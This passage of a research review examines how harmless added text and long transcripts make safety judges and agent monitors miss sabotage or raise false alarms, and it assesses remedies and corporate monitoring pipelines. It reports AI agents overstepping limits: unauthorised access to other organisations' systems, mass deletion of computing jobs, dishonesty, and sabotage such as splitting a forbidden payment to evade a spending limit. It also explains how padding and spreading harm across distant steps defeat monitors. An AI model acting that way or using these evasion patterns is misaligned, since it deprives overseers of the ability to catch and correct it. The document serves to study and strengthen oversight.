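The researchers give two reasons. Signs of sabotage were easier to find in a short text, and the monitors gave unusually low suspicion scores to innocent transcripts from agents without extended reasoning. Transcripts from agents with extended reasoning also differed in content, not only in length. But with the best form of filtering, agents that reasoned at length were easier to catch than agents that didn't.

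The scores of innocent transcripts determine where an operator can put the threshold. Suppose innocent transcripts score 1 or 2 and harmful ones score 3 or 4, so a threshold of 3 separates them perfectly. If half of the innocent transcripts start to score 3, the operator can keep the threshold and flag half of the innocent agents, or raise it to 4 and miss every harmful transcript that scores 3. An experiment can therefore show a monitor missing attacks when the underlying problem is that it scores innocent transcripts too high.

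### Why added text pushes verdicts in different directions

The main experiments on added text disagree about the direction of the errors:

| Judges | Added text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guard models (She and colleagues) | Wikipedia passages around a user's query | More misses, fewer false alarms |
| Guard models (*LongGuard*) | Up to 32,768 words of Wikipedia text | More misses, and fewer false alarms in nine of 13 models |
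| Graders (Weng and colleagues) | Version tags and dates in the policy | 35 of 43 changed verdicts went to "unsafe" |
| Monitors (Martin and Roger) | Up to 800,000 tokens of coding work | More misses, with false alarms held below 2% |
| Monitors (Yang and colleagues) | Email and file searches | Innocent transcripts scored as high as harmful ones |

These directions are averages. For the average guard, She and colleagues found that about a third of the changed verdicts on safe queries were new false alarms.

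The cases differ partly in what the added text suggests about the item being judged. Peaceful encyclopedia passages may make a request seem safe, and version tags may make a policy seem stricter. The email and file searches were part of the agent's own behaviour, which the monitor had to judge, and the scorecard described needless searching as suspicious.

The same graders can shift towards either verdict, depending on the text. When Weng and colleagues rewrote their policy so that the conditions for "safe" came before those for "unsafe", three of the four smaller graders shifted towards "safe". The rewrite may also change the policy's meaning by changing which verdict it favours in borderline cases.

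Judges may also have different defaults when they are unsure. Yang and colleagues suggest that overloaded monitors default to suspicion, while She and colleagues suggest that complicated inputs might make a guard default to "safe". The prompt may influence the default. Yang and colleagues' prompt asked the monitor to imagine a supervisor discovering that it had failed to flag the transcript, and to consider whether it could justify that decision. Although the prompt also warned against flagging everything, an uncertain monitor might well choose a higher score.

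The experiments also measure errors differently. Martin and Roger asked for a yes-or-no answer and kept false alarms rare, so a loss of ability in the monitor would appear mainly as misses. Yang and colleagues compared average scores without fixing a threshold, so the same loss could appear as higher scores for innocent transcripts. The two results may reflect the same weakness. Researchers could check by giving the same monitor one set of long transcripts with both prompts and recording both a score and a yes-or-no answer each time.

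Finally, added context may affect models differently. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) measured how often agents refused harmful requests as their context grew, which is related to judging but a different task. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate had risen from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's had fallen from about 80% to about 10%.

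## What makes verdicts more stable?

Because harmless text can cause both misses and false alarms, reducing one can make the other worse. Researchers have tried longer reasoning, clearer instructions, shorter inputs and changes to the models themselves. Shortening the input has produced some of the largest gains so far, but it often increases false alarms.

### More reasoning

She et al. repeated their experiment on retrieved documents with GPT-oss-120B set to high reasoning effort instead of low. Its flip rate fell by about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 points on replies. Fewer of the flips on queries were new errors, but the model still missed more harmful queries with documents than without them.

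GPT-oss-120B initially changed only about 3% of its verdicts on queries, so 0.5 points is roughly a sixth of its flips. Longer reasoning also makes every verdict slower and more expensive, and sometimes the model runs out of tokens before reaching one. This happened to GPT-oss-20B in about 20% of cases, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

Reasoning helped some monitors of agent transcripts much more. In Anthropic's test, it raised Opus 4.6's detection from 5% to 32% when harmless text surrounded the harmful part, but made no clear difference when the harmless text came only before the harmful part. Martin and Roger found that more reasoning usually raised detection. However, GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget on MonitorBench transcripts with padding in front, and Opus 4.6 didn't use the larger budget.

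The gains from reasoning are larger on general questions. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its Instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3%, and its Worst-tail Degradation fell from 19.7% to 6.4%. The improvement was smaller on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, where Instability fell from 3.1% to 1.7% and Worst-tail Degradation from 11.8% to 7.6%. A little reasoning produced most of the improvement. Low effort brought GPT-5.4 close to GPT-5.5, but going from medium to high effort didn't reduce Worst-tail Degradation for either model.

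Reasoning may have done so little for GPT-oss-120B as a guard because safety judges rarely have to calculate anything. On the MMLU-Pro questions where irrelevant text hurt GPT-5.4 most, about 62% of the new errors were calculation errors. High reasoning effort largely eliminated those, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Those remaining errors resemble the mistakes a safety judge is likely to make, such as judging the wrong part of the input or misapplying the policy.

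### Clearer instructions

She et al. also rewrote the guards' prompts, telling the guards that the input might contain retrieved documents and to ignore them. The flip rate on replies fell for all five guards. On queries it fell for only three, and the share of flips that were new errors rose for four of the five.

The share of flips that are new errors can rise even when the number of new errors falls. For example, if the new prompt reduced a guard's flips from 100 to 80 and its new errors from 70 to 64, the share would rise from 70% to 80%. But two of the five guards flipped at least as often with the new prompt, and the share rose for all but one of the five, so at least one guard must have made more new errors than before.

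A different instruction worked much better for one grader, GPT-4o-mini. Zhou and colleagues tested it with two grading prompts. The general prompt included an instruction to judge content and not tone, among several others. The shorter one had instructions to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to decide only whether the reply contained specific, convincing and usable harmful content. For the added text that had misled the grader most, the shorter prompt reduced the share of correct "unsafe" verdicts that changed to "safe" from 19.9% to 1.7%.

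That text made a new claim, so it is closer to a deliberate attack than to harmless context. But the shorter prompt also helped against texts that changed only the tone of a harmful reply. The worst of these changed 4.8% of correct verdicts with the general prompt, and none changed more than 0.3% with the shorter one. The grader did slightly worse on refusals with the shorter prompt. A closing lecture about the dangers of the topic turned 2.3% of correct "safe" verdicts into false alarms, compared with 0.4% with the general prompt. The difference is about five refusals, so it could be chance.

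The shorter prompt takes no extra compute to run. It may help guard models less, because they learn a fixed task and prompt format in training. Alloula and colleagues found that judges often kept applying the standard they had learned even when the written policy changed, and the guard models that She and colleagues tested responded only weakly to the instruction about documents. Nobody has tried Zhou and colleagues' content-only prompt on inputs with retrieved documents.

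#### Reminders inside the transcript

Monitors could recognise an obvious attack when the transcript ended right after it. To recreate that situation throughout a long transcript, Martin and Roger inserted a reminder after every tool call, telling the monitor to look for malicious actions. The reminders helped monitors catch the obvious attacks, but not the subtler MonitorBench attacks with 300,000 harmless tokens on each side.

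Adding a 30-token reminder after each of 1,000 tool calls makes a 500,000-token transcript only 6% longer. But a reminder only repeats the monitor's task. The monitor still has to find and understand the relevant history to decide, for example, whether an agent had a good reason to disable a firewall.

### Less text at a time

Operators can also split the input into shorter pieces. Safeguards other than the guard models in SafetyNIAH need this too. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that the detection rates of four external safeguards fell by at least 25 percentage points when harmful material was mixed with longer harmless material.

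#### Windows

An operator can have the judge read the input in separate stretches, called windows, and treat the whole input as unsafe if the judge flags any window. Shorter windows counter dilution by harmless text, because a 200-token unsafe passage makes up 5% of a 4,000-token window however long the whole input is.

A border between two windows can cut an unsafe passage in half, so many systems let neighbouring windows overlap. For an input of L tokens, windows of W tokens and an overlap of V tokens,

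number of windows = (L − V) / (W − V), rounded up

With L = 100,000, W = 4,000 and V = 1,000, the judge reads 33 windows, or 132,000 tokens. Any passage of up to 1,000 tokens fits inside at least one window. A larger overlap keeps longer passages whole but makes the judge read more text twice.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two small guard models from Astroware AI that use this approach. To keep the delay short, the models check a single window immediately and slide a window over longer inputs in the background. They may therefore find an unsafe passage only after the chatbot has started to answer. Their benchmark scores are little evidence of how well this works, because they come from seven collections of short prompts, with average lengths between 11 and 131 words by *LongGuard*'s count.

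*LongGuard* tests splitting directly. The researchers cut the SafetyNIAH inputs into windows without overlap and ran six guards on each window. The table shows average results for inputs of 32,768 words, with F1 scores out of 100.

| Window size | Number of windows | False alarm rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 1 | about 16% | 40.2 |
| 512 words | 64 | 35% | 77.5 |
| 256 words | 128 | 45% | 78.1 |
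| 128 words | 256 | 58% | 77.4 |
| 64 words | 512 | 75% | 76.1 |

Splitting inputs into windows nearly doubled the F1 score. Window size hardly affected it, but the false alarm rate more than doubled from the largest windows to the smallest. An operator who chose a window size by F1 alone could easily pick one that flags half of all harmless inputs.

The researchers' final method keeps false alarms lower. The guard first reads the whole input, and if it returns "unsafe", that verdict stands. Otherwise the system may split the input into windows whose size depends on the input's length and on whether the guard is judging a request or a reply. The researchers chose these sizes using 70% of the needles and tested them on the rest. The average F1 score over all lengths rose from 64.9 to 82.0, but false alarms still rose from 16.9% to 29.4%.

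The method is a good tradeoff in SafetyNIAH, where 58% of the inputs contain an unsafe needle, but it would be a poor one in most live filters, where unsafe inputs are much rarer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unsafe. At the measured rates, the method would wrongly flag about 2,911 safe inputs instead of 1,675, and it would catch at most 100 more unsafe ones.

The method takes more computation than a single reading, and the gap grows with the length of the text. It processes 1.4 times as many tokens at 256 words and 2.9 times as many at 32,768 words. Choosing the window size by length and type of text adds little. Across five benchmarks, the average gain was 20.4 points with a single fixed setting and 21.8 points with the full method.

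Two of those benchmarks contain deliberate attacks. On the three that use harmless padding, the average gain was between 17 and 27 points. Gains also varied widely by guard. Over all five benchmarks, the two NemotronGuard models gained 40 points each and Llama Guard 3 gained 26, but Qwen3Guard gained less than 2 and PolyGuard gained nothing. Those two started with the highest scores of the six guards.

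Part of the improvement probably has nothing to do with dilution. The method never overrules a guard that has called the whole input unsafe, so it shouldn't be able to reduce false alarms. Yet on one set of long replies, the false alarm rate fell slightly, from 24.9% to 23.7%. The method probably replaced some unreadable verdicts on whole inputs, which had counted as false alarms, with readable verdicts on the windows. The same effect may help explain the large gains of the NemotronGuard models.

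#### How false alarms add up

Every extra window gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. If each harmless window has a probability f of causing one, independently of the others, then for n windows

false alarm rate for the whole transcript = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of windows (f) and each transcript has 50 windows (n), it wrongly flags about 4.9% of transcripts. To lower the transcript rate to 0.1%, the operator would need a rate of about 0.002% per window. That usually requires raising the threshold for "unsafe", which makes the judge miss more unsafe content.

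Windows from the same transcript aren't independent. If one window about computer security triggers a false alarm, other windows on the same subject may too. False alarms then cluster in fewer transcripts, so the share of transcripts with a false alarm is lower than it would be if the windows were independent. In the example, that share must be between 0.1% and 5% (50 times 0.1%), however the windows are related.

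In *LongGuard*'s tests with 512-word windows, the false alarm rate rose from 14.2% for inputs that fit into one window to 34.9% for inputs of 64 windows. An independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm from each additional window would produce about the same increase. The rate might be higher for ordinary text, because the researchers had removed any padding that their filtering guards flagged.

#### Evidence in different windows

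Splitting works when a single passage is enough to show that something is wrong. In one violation in *Paranoid Monitors*, an agent avoids a forbidden payment of $9,500 by sending three payments of $3,100. A window that contains only one of these payments shows an ordinary transfer. If an agent turns off a backup and deletes the files 300,000 tokens later, no window of a few thousand tokens contains both actions.

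Missing context can also cause false alarms. An agent that deletes a customer database looks dangerous in a window that doesn't include the user's request to delete it. Operators can reduce these false alarms by repeating the user's initial instructions at the top of every window, though this uses more tokens. The repeated instructions don't help a judge connect two distant actions, and they leave out any permission the user gave later in the session.

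#### Repeated checks as the transcript grows

Another approach is to keep the history and check more often. Martin and Roger ran a monitor on the full transcript up to each of the agent's actions. They also tried checking only some of these points to save money. More frequent checks improved detection because the monitor was more likely to run while a harmful action was still recent.

Checking right after an action removes the harmless text that follows it but leaves the text before it. In Anthropic's test on MonitorBench Hard, this would probably raise detection by the monitor without reasoning from 5% to about 68%, still below the 90% it reached without padding.

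Repeated checks can be expensive because the monitor keeps rereading the beginning. If it checks a transcript of L tokens at n evenly spaced points, it reads

L × (n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. Ten checks of a 500,000-token transcript require 2.75 million tokens, 5.5 times as many as a single reading, and 100 checks require about 25 million. Systems that store and reuse the computation for earlier text can avoid much of this cost. Frequent checks also create more opportunities for false alarms, although these should overlap heavily when each check covers mostly the same text.

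#### Extracting passages before scoring

A monitor can also shorten the input by extracting the relevant passages. Aether, a research group, noticed that monitors often quoted incriminating passages from an agent's reasoning but still gave it a low suspicion score. The group therefore had a second model assign the score from only the quotes and the original task. The study of monitors' access to information later tested this extract-and-evaluate method.

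Aether tested the method on single-step coding tasks, using GPT-4.1-mini for both steps of the method and a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. Overall, it caught 12.0 percentage points more sabotage than the next-best monitor. It caught 18.2 points more on subtle side tasks but 0.3 points less on obvious ones. When the larger GPT-4.1 scored the quotes, the overall gain rose to 27.3 points, but the competing monitors still used GPT-4.1-mini.

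Asking a single monitor to list its quotes before scoring made no significant difference, which suggests that hiding the rest of the text from the scoring model matters. However, the scoring model also had a new prompt that explained what different scores meant, so some of the gain may come from the prompt rather than the shorter input.

The scoring model can't recover a passage that the extracting model left out. In one side task, the agent had to make its code needlessly long. The extracting model often omitted the passages that mentioned this goal, and detection stayed low. A reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did better at extraction and raised the gain on subtle tasks from 18.2 to 27.8 points.

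The extracting model still has to read the whole transcript, and when the transcript is long, it may overlook a harmful action for the same reasons that an ordinary monitor does. Aether also expects it to select more passages unrelated to the sabotage from long transcripts. The scoring model might then consider harmless behaviour suspicious because it can't see the context.

In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) add information to the transcript instead of only removing it. Their hints mark where each command came from, which actions affect security, and which effects the task doesn't allow. The hints substantially improved weak extract-and-evaluate monitors and required little extra computing. Links between commands can also help monitors detect harm that an agent spreads over many steps, which is hard to detect when each window is judged separately. The hints give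 the monitor evidence about the correct verdict, so they don't count as harmless, irrelevant context.

#### The two-stage ledger

Yang and colleagues designed their ledger method for long transcripts. In the first stage, a model reads the whole transcript and lists the relevant facts in a neutral tone, as if it were processing a log. In the second, another model sees only this list, checks it against a set of rules, and gives the suspicion score.

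For transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap rose from about zero to more than 1.5 for most of the four violations. All seven models got better at detecting payments that broke a spending limit. The neutral tone also stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from refusing to score split payments.

The same neutral tone created a new problem because a plain list of small payments sometimes didn't show that they were part of one forbidden payment. The second model then gave them low scores. The weakest monitor, Claude Haiku 3.5, improved little on the harder violations even with the ledger.

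The comparison favours the ledger because the researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each violation. The ledger's first stage had instructions about which facts to collect, while the ordinary monitor had to look for suspicious behaviour in general. Xu's monitors also did better on longer sessions with an explicit rule for detecting leaks, so the specific instructions may account for much of the ledger's gain. Giving an ordinary monitor the same instructions would show how much the second stage adds. In practice, an operator who doesn't know what an agent might do wrong can't write a prompt for each possibility.

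### Changing the model

*LongGuard* also includes a method that changes how a guard processes the text, without any retraining. It acts on the few attention heads that give the unsafe passage much more weight than the padding. For those heads, the researchers divide the scores behind the attention weights by a number τ between 0 and 1. If one token had r times the weight of another, it now has

r^(1/τ)

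times the weight. In the earlier example, a 200-token passage in a 20,000-token input received 9% of a head's attention. With τ = 0.5, the ratio rises from 10 to 100, and the passage receives 50%. The guard doesn't need to know where the passage is, because the change strengthens whatever preference the head already has.

This method, called attention-head sharpening, raised the average F1 score on SafetyNIAH from 64.9 to 76.4. False alarms rose from 16.9% to 21.9%, a smaller increase than with windows. It also uses fewer tokens than windows do, at most about 1.8 times as many as a single reading. But it works much less well on the longest inputs, those of 32,768 words, where its best setting reached an F1 score of 56.2 and the best window size reached 78.1. Operators also need access to the model's internals, so they can't use the method on a judge they rent from a commercial provider.

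#### Training on long inputs

Training offers a more lasting solution if it carries over to new kinds of harm. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on monitoring tasks with up to 65,000 tokens of context, using two kinds of data, one of which was real transcripts with artificial one-line attacks inserted. The trained model became much better at finding similar attacks, but its detection of the subtler MonitorBench attacks after padding didn't improve significantly.

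The other kind of data was computer-generated logs, such as a company's record of spending approvals, together with a policy on who needed approval for what. Training on these logs made the model slightly better at detecting obvious attacks but worse on padded MonitorBench transcripts. Adding more varied logs didn't help.

Martin and Roger suspect that the model trained on inserted attacks had mainly learned to notice commands that looked out of place. The large gain on similar attacks still suggests that GPT-4.1 could do better on long transcripts than it does by default. It lacks training data that teaches it to recognise less obvious harm.

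Training can also make a model less stable. Zhang and colleagues followed the open model Olmo 3 7B through its development. Training it to imitate example answers changed its accuracy only a little but substantially increased its Instability. The next stage, which trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones, increased both.

The training data may also matter. Further training of the same partly trained model led to a Worst-tail Degradation of 20.0% with a mixture of general and question-and-answer text, and 16.1% with a mixture of code and mathematics. Accuracy was similar, at 44.9% and 43.1%. These results concern general questions, but they give developers a reason to measure a guard's stability after every stage of training.

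Developers could train a guard for stability directly by showing it each request with and without harmless context and requiring the same label for both. *HaloGuard 1.0* takes a related approach, pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones that share their topic and vocabulary but differ in intent, so that the guard can't rely on keywords. Pairs that differ only in irrelevant text could similarly discourage a guard from relying on that text.

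### Several judges

Running the same judge several times removes some noise, but it does little to correct errors that the added text consistently causes. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, the largest flip rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%.

Different judges might do better, because irrelevant text tends to affect each model on different items. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between models in which answers changed, and Weng and colleagues found little overlap between graders when they reworded a policy. Suppose three judges each make a new error on 5% of items, independently of one another. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens on

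3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

of items. The operator pays for three verdicts instead of one. If the judges always made their errors on the same items, the vote would still be wrong on 5%, and the extra verdicts would be wasted.

Voting fails when harmless text pushes most judges in the same direction. In SafetyNIAH's longest inputs, the average guard caught only 25% of unsafe needles. A majority vote of three independent guards at that rate would catch about 16%. Flagging an input whenever any of the three guards flags it would raise detection to 58%, but if each guard has a false alarm rate of 14%, the combined rate would be 36%. Voting may therefore help when a short addition flips scattered verdicts, but on long inputs the operator would first have to improve the individual judges.

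The main experiments on harmless context scored judges one at a time, so these figures are only estimates. Zhou and colleagues recommend majority votes by several judges but didn't test them. Aether suggests using several models for the extraction step, since they are less likely to all overlook the same passage, but hasn't tested that either. A first test wouldn't require new model runs, because Zhou and colleagues have released the individual verdicts of all eight judges on the same replies, with and without the added text. Anyone could use these to calculate how different panels would have voted.

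## How far can a verdict on a long transcript be trusted?

No remedy tested so far makes a safety judge's verdicts fully independent of harmless context, so people who use the verdicts have to accept some errors. When a benchmark combines many verdicts into one score, errors in opposite directions can cancel. A monitor has to find particular harmful transcripts, and correct verdicts on others don't make up for missing one.

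### Benchmark scores

Let r be the share of test runs in which an agent really behaves unsafely, m the judge's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. The unsafe rate that the benchmark reports is

r′ = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f

The first term is the share of runs that are unsafe and caught, and the second is the share that are safe but wrongly flagged.

Suppose an agent behaves unsafely in 100 of 1,000 runs. A new version behaves the same way but opens many more harmless files, so its transcripts are longer. The table uses invented error rates to show what the benchmark could report.

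| Transcripts | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Measured unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10% | 2% | 90 | 18 | 10.8% |
| Long, more misses | 50% | 2% | 50 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Long, more false alarms | 10% | 10% | 90 | 90 | 18.0% |
| Long, more of both | 40% | 5.3% | 60 | 48 | 10.8% |

The true rate is 10% in every row. In the second row, the new version looks over a third safer than the old one only because the judge misses more. In the last row, the score is the same as for short transcripts, but the judge is wrong about 88 runs instead of 28.

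If the judge has the same error rates for two agents with true rates r₁ and r₂, the measured gap between them is

r₁′ − r₂′ = (r₁ − r₂)(1 − m − f)

The errors shrink the gap between the agents but keep them in the right order, as long as m + f is less than 1. The order can change when one agent writes longer transcripts than the other. An agent with a true rate of 8% and short transcripts would score 9.0% with the error rates in the first row. An agent with a true rate of 12% and long transcripts would score 7.8% with those in the second row and look safer.

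Researchers who know the error rates can recover the true rate:

r = (r′ − f) / (1 − m − f)

For the second row, this gives (6.8% − 2%) / 0.48 = 10%. Using the miss rate from short transcripts instead gives 5.5%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 6.8%, so the error rates have to be measured on transcripts like those in the benchmark.

#### Rankings

Small changes in verdicts matter most when models have similar scores. Weng and colleagues found that rewording the policy changed the pass/fail verdict on 2.9% to 7.4% of items. Those changes could cancel out, or they could move a model's score by as much as 7.4 percentage points if they all went in the same direction.

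Zhou and colleagues tested how stable a safety ranking is with no text added to the replies. They ranked four chatbots by how often each judge called their replies unsafe. They then resampled the replies 2,000 times, with replacement, and checked how often the same chatbot ranked safest. For six of the seven language-model judges, the same chatbot ranked safest in only 39% to 85% of the samples. Picking a chatbot at random would give 25%.

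The researchers conclude that they can't tell whether their added text changed the ranking of the four chatbots, partly because the chatbots' unsafe rates were all between 93% and 100%. With about 75 harmful replies per chatbot, that range is about five replies. Each chatbot also came out safest according to at least one judge.

A stable ranking isn't necessarily correct. The keyword filter, which only checks for phrases such as "I'm sorry", ranked the same chatbot safest in 93% of the samples. Only gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was more consistent, at 98%.

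Misses also increase the number of runs that a benchmark needs. With a perfect judge, researchers need about 880 runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true unsafe-run rates of 8% and 12%. That number rises to about 2,700 if the judge misses half of the unsafe runs and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones.

### Judges compared with human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges for use in research on attacks, where judges count how often chatbots give harmful replies. The researchers collected replies from four open chatbots to 100 harmful requests, some put plainly and others as part of an attack. People rated the harmfulness of 6,642 replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted those rated 3 or higher as harmful.

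The main comparison used 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On average, the judges did little better. Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much. For one judge, JailJudge, the AUC on replies from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 (0.5 is chance), depending on the attack.

These results come from an unusually hard set of replies. People rated only replies that another judge had already called harmful, so the set leaves out most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The human raters found 5,205 of the 6,642 replies harmless. The judges would probably do much better on an unfiltered set, so the study doesn't show that safety verdicts in general are no better than chance.

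The standard the human raters used may also explain some of the disagreement. They rated a reply as harmful if the chatbot tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. A judge that looks for usable instructions could reasonably rate such a reply as harmless.

The researchers correct reported success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved the attack ranked most successful to last place. But the correction only removes false alarms and doesn't count the unsafe runs the judge missed. In the second row of the first table, 50 of the 68 flagged runs are unsafe, so multiplying 6.8% by 50/68 gives 5%, half the true rate.

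False alarms matter more when researchers collect many replies to each request and count a success if the judge flags any of them, because one false alarm is then enough to count as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends counting a success only when the judge has flagged several replies to the same request.

The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. A judge with 59% accuracy overall was right on only 30% of the replies that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors were independent, its accuracy on those replies would have been near 59%. The verdict changes that rewording causes overlap much less between judges, so a majority vote may help with those but not with replies that most judges already get wrong.

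This study didn't test harmless context, but it shows that a judge's high agreement with people on one set of replies doesn't guarantee high agreement on another. Long transcripts differ from the short texts used in most judge tests at least as much as those sets of replies differ from each other.

### Why alarm counts don't reveal misses

Suppose an operator uses a monitor to check one million transcripts, 100 of which are harmful. The monitor wrongly flags 2% of the harmless transcripts and misses 5 of the harmful ones. Then the agents start working in longer sessions, and the monitor misses 50 harmful transcripts instead of 5.

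| | 5 misses | 50 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts flagged | 95 | 50 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged | 19,998 | 19,998 |
| All alarms | 20,093 | 20,048 |
| Harmful share of alarms | 0.47% | 0.25% |

Misses rise tenfold, but the number of alarms falls by only 45, or 0.2%. Even if false alarms were independent of one another, their number would typically vary by about 140 from one batch of a million transcripts to the next. The operator therefore can't detect the extra misses by counting alarms.

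The harmful share of alarms falls by almost half, but reviewers would take a long time to notice. If they read 50 randomly chosen alarms a week, they would find a harmful transcript about once every four weeks before the change and once every eight weeks after it. They might also take the drop to mean the agents had become safer.

To measure misses, the operator needs transcripts known to be harmful. If the operator secretly adds 100 of them at the new length, the monitor would probably flag about 50 instead of 95, making the drop in detection obvious. This works only if the harm in the added transcripts resembles the harm that real agents would do.

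### What AI companies rely on monitors for

Anthropic and OpenAI both use monitors to check their own AI agents, mostly after the agents have acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes them as the only companies known to have published information about this kind of monitoring.

In its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the model poses no significant risk of acting on its own in ways that lead to catastrophe. It lists automatic monitoring of its staff's use of Claude Code among its safeguards. In April, Anthropic wrote that its monitors probably detect most kinds of harm a coding agent could do, except deliberately poor work.

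#### From an action to a human reviewer

A harmful action has to pass through several stages before a person sees it. According to Anthropic, the monitor that reads both an agent's input and output samples 25% of the steps in which the most common coding agents take an action. Most transcripts have many such steps, so the monitor covers most of those agents' work. It checks only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. Filters then discard 95% of the alarms, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week.

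Anthropic reports this monitor's accuracy on transcripts with up to 400,000 harmless tokens added. That length is close to realistic, although coding transcripts are often longer.

There is much less evidence about the filters. Anthropic hid five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and four got through to reviewers. With so few transcripts, the true share that gets through could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The company also changes the filters regularly without measuring how many harmful transcripts they discard. In two real incidents, Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a reviewer, probably because the filters focus on more dangerous behaviour.

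A rough calculation shows how the losses add up:

chance that a person sees the action = (share monitored) × (detection rate) × (share that passes the filters)

The blog ai.rud.is reports that by August, roughly half of the text from these coding agents reached the monitor at some point. The overall chance of detection is 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.8 = 27%, using the 68% detection rate from the harder test with padding before the harmful part and four fifths passing the filters. With padding on both sides, the detection rate is 5% and the overall chance is 2%. The real chance could be higher because a second monitor reads the agents' output and both monitors check many steps of the same session.

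Anthropic's case doesn't depend on catching every harmful action. Anthropic argues that a model that tried to do serious harm would probably try more than once, so the monitors only need to catch one attempt. If each of k attempts has an independent chance d of reaching a reviewer, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

If a judge has probability d of catching each attempt, its chance of catching at least one of five is about 80% when d is 27% but only 10% when d is 2%. This assumes the attempts are independent, which they may not be. If an agent tends to act late in long sessions that the operator checks only afterwards, the judge could miss all five for the same reason.

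#### What outsiders can check

GovAI argues that outsiders can't judge how well either company's monitoring works. Anthropic mostly reports how often its monitors flag test transcripts, rather than the measure that matters, which is how often those transcripts reach a person.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged on their own. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The problem is probably worse for long transcripts, since people are also likely to overlook one bad command among hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the monitor missed the same command, comparing it with the employees would not reveal the error.

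#### Transcripts that no monitor read

A monitor also can't flag a transcript it never receives. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. To find such cases quickly, it had used an AI agent to search for test runs where Claude might have had internet access, and then scanned about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident.

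The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, because it learned of the first three incidents only by reviewing old transcripts. But the incidents are weak evidence about the accuracy of the monitors, because Anthropic had already written in April that its automated monitoring of internal use didn't cover most evaluations. They are better evidence that a company can't infer good behaviour from a lack of alerts when it hasn't checked the relevant transcripts.

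Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended offline monitoring to most other internal work by its most advanced agents. Wider coverage produces more false alarms. The full search for the incidents covered about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a search of that size would produce 481,000 false alarms, and a team that reads 50 a week would need about 185 years to review them.

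### Reasons for more confidence

In the tests so far, adding text to replies hardly changed gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdicts, and rewording the policy hardly changed GPT-5.6-sol's. Newer models can also be steadier than older ones. For example, GPT-5.5's verdicts changed less than GPT-5.4's.

Large differences between models also remain visible when the judge makes large errors. Suppose one agent behaves unsafely in 2% of runs and another in 30%. If the judge misses 10% of the first agent's unsafe runs and 50% of the second's, and wrongly flags 2% of each agent's safe runs, the measured rates are 3.8% and 16.4%, so the second agent still looks far worse.

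Anthropic reports that its monitoring found several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took during internal use, as well as some dishonesty that nobody had noticed. The transcripts were natural, so this evidence avoids the weaknesses of artificially padded ones. But it can't show how many other harmful actions the monitors missed.

Letting the monitor reason before it answers also helped on most of Anthropic's tests that had no padding. In one set of 69 transcripts in which Mythos Preview had completed a harmful side task, detection rose from 70% to 93%. The monitor also flagged more ordinary internal traffic, 1% instead of 0.3%. Some of the gain may therefore come from the monitor flagging more readily, although the two traffic figures come from different periods and the traffic may have changed.

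### Judge Cards

Weng and colleagues propose that every safety benchmark publish a Judge Card, a short report on how stable its judge is. It lists the results of their tests with the exact model version, the date, the number of reruns and the treatment of unreadable answers. It also combines the results into one score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − 5 × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U], or 0 if the result is negative

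- E is the excess flip rate for rewordings that keep the policy's meaning, with negative values counted as 0.
- D is the share of verdict changes that go in the expected direction when the policy becomes more lenient.
- U is the share of all flips that occur on clear transcripts after an equivalent rewording.

For GPT-5.4-mini, E is 0.011, D is 0.992 and U is 0.18, so the score is 1 − 5 × (0.0044 + 0.0024 + 0.054) = 0.70. The table compares the scores with the effect of adding version tags and dates to the policy, an effect the formula doesn't include.

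| Judge | Score | Rating | U | Verdicts changed by metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.70 | Moderate | 18% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.54 | Fragile | 31% | not reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.47 | Fragile | 31% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.28 | Unreliable | 43% | 5.0% |
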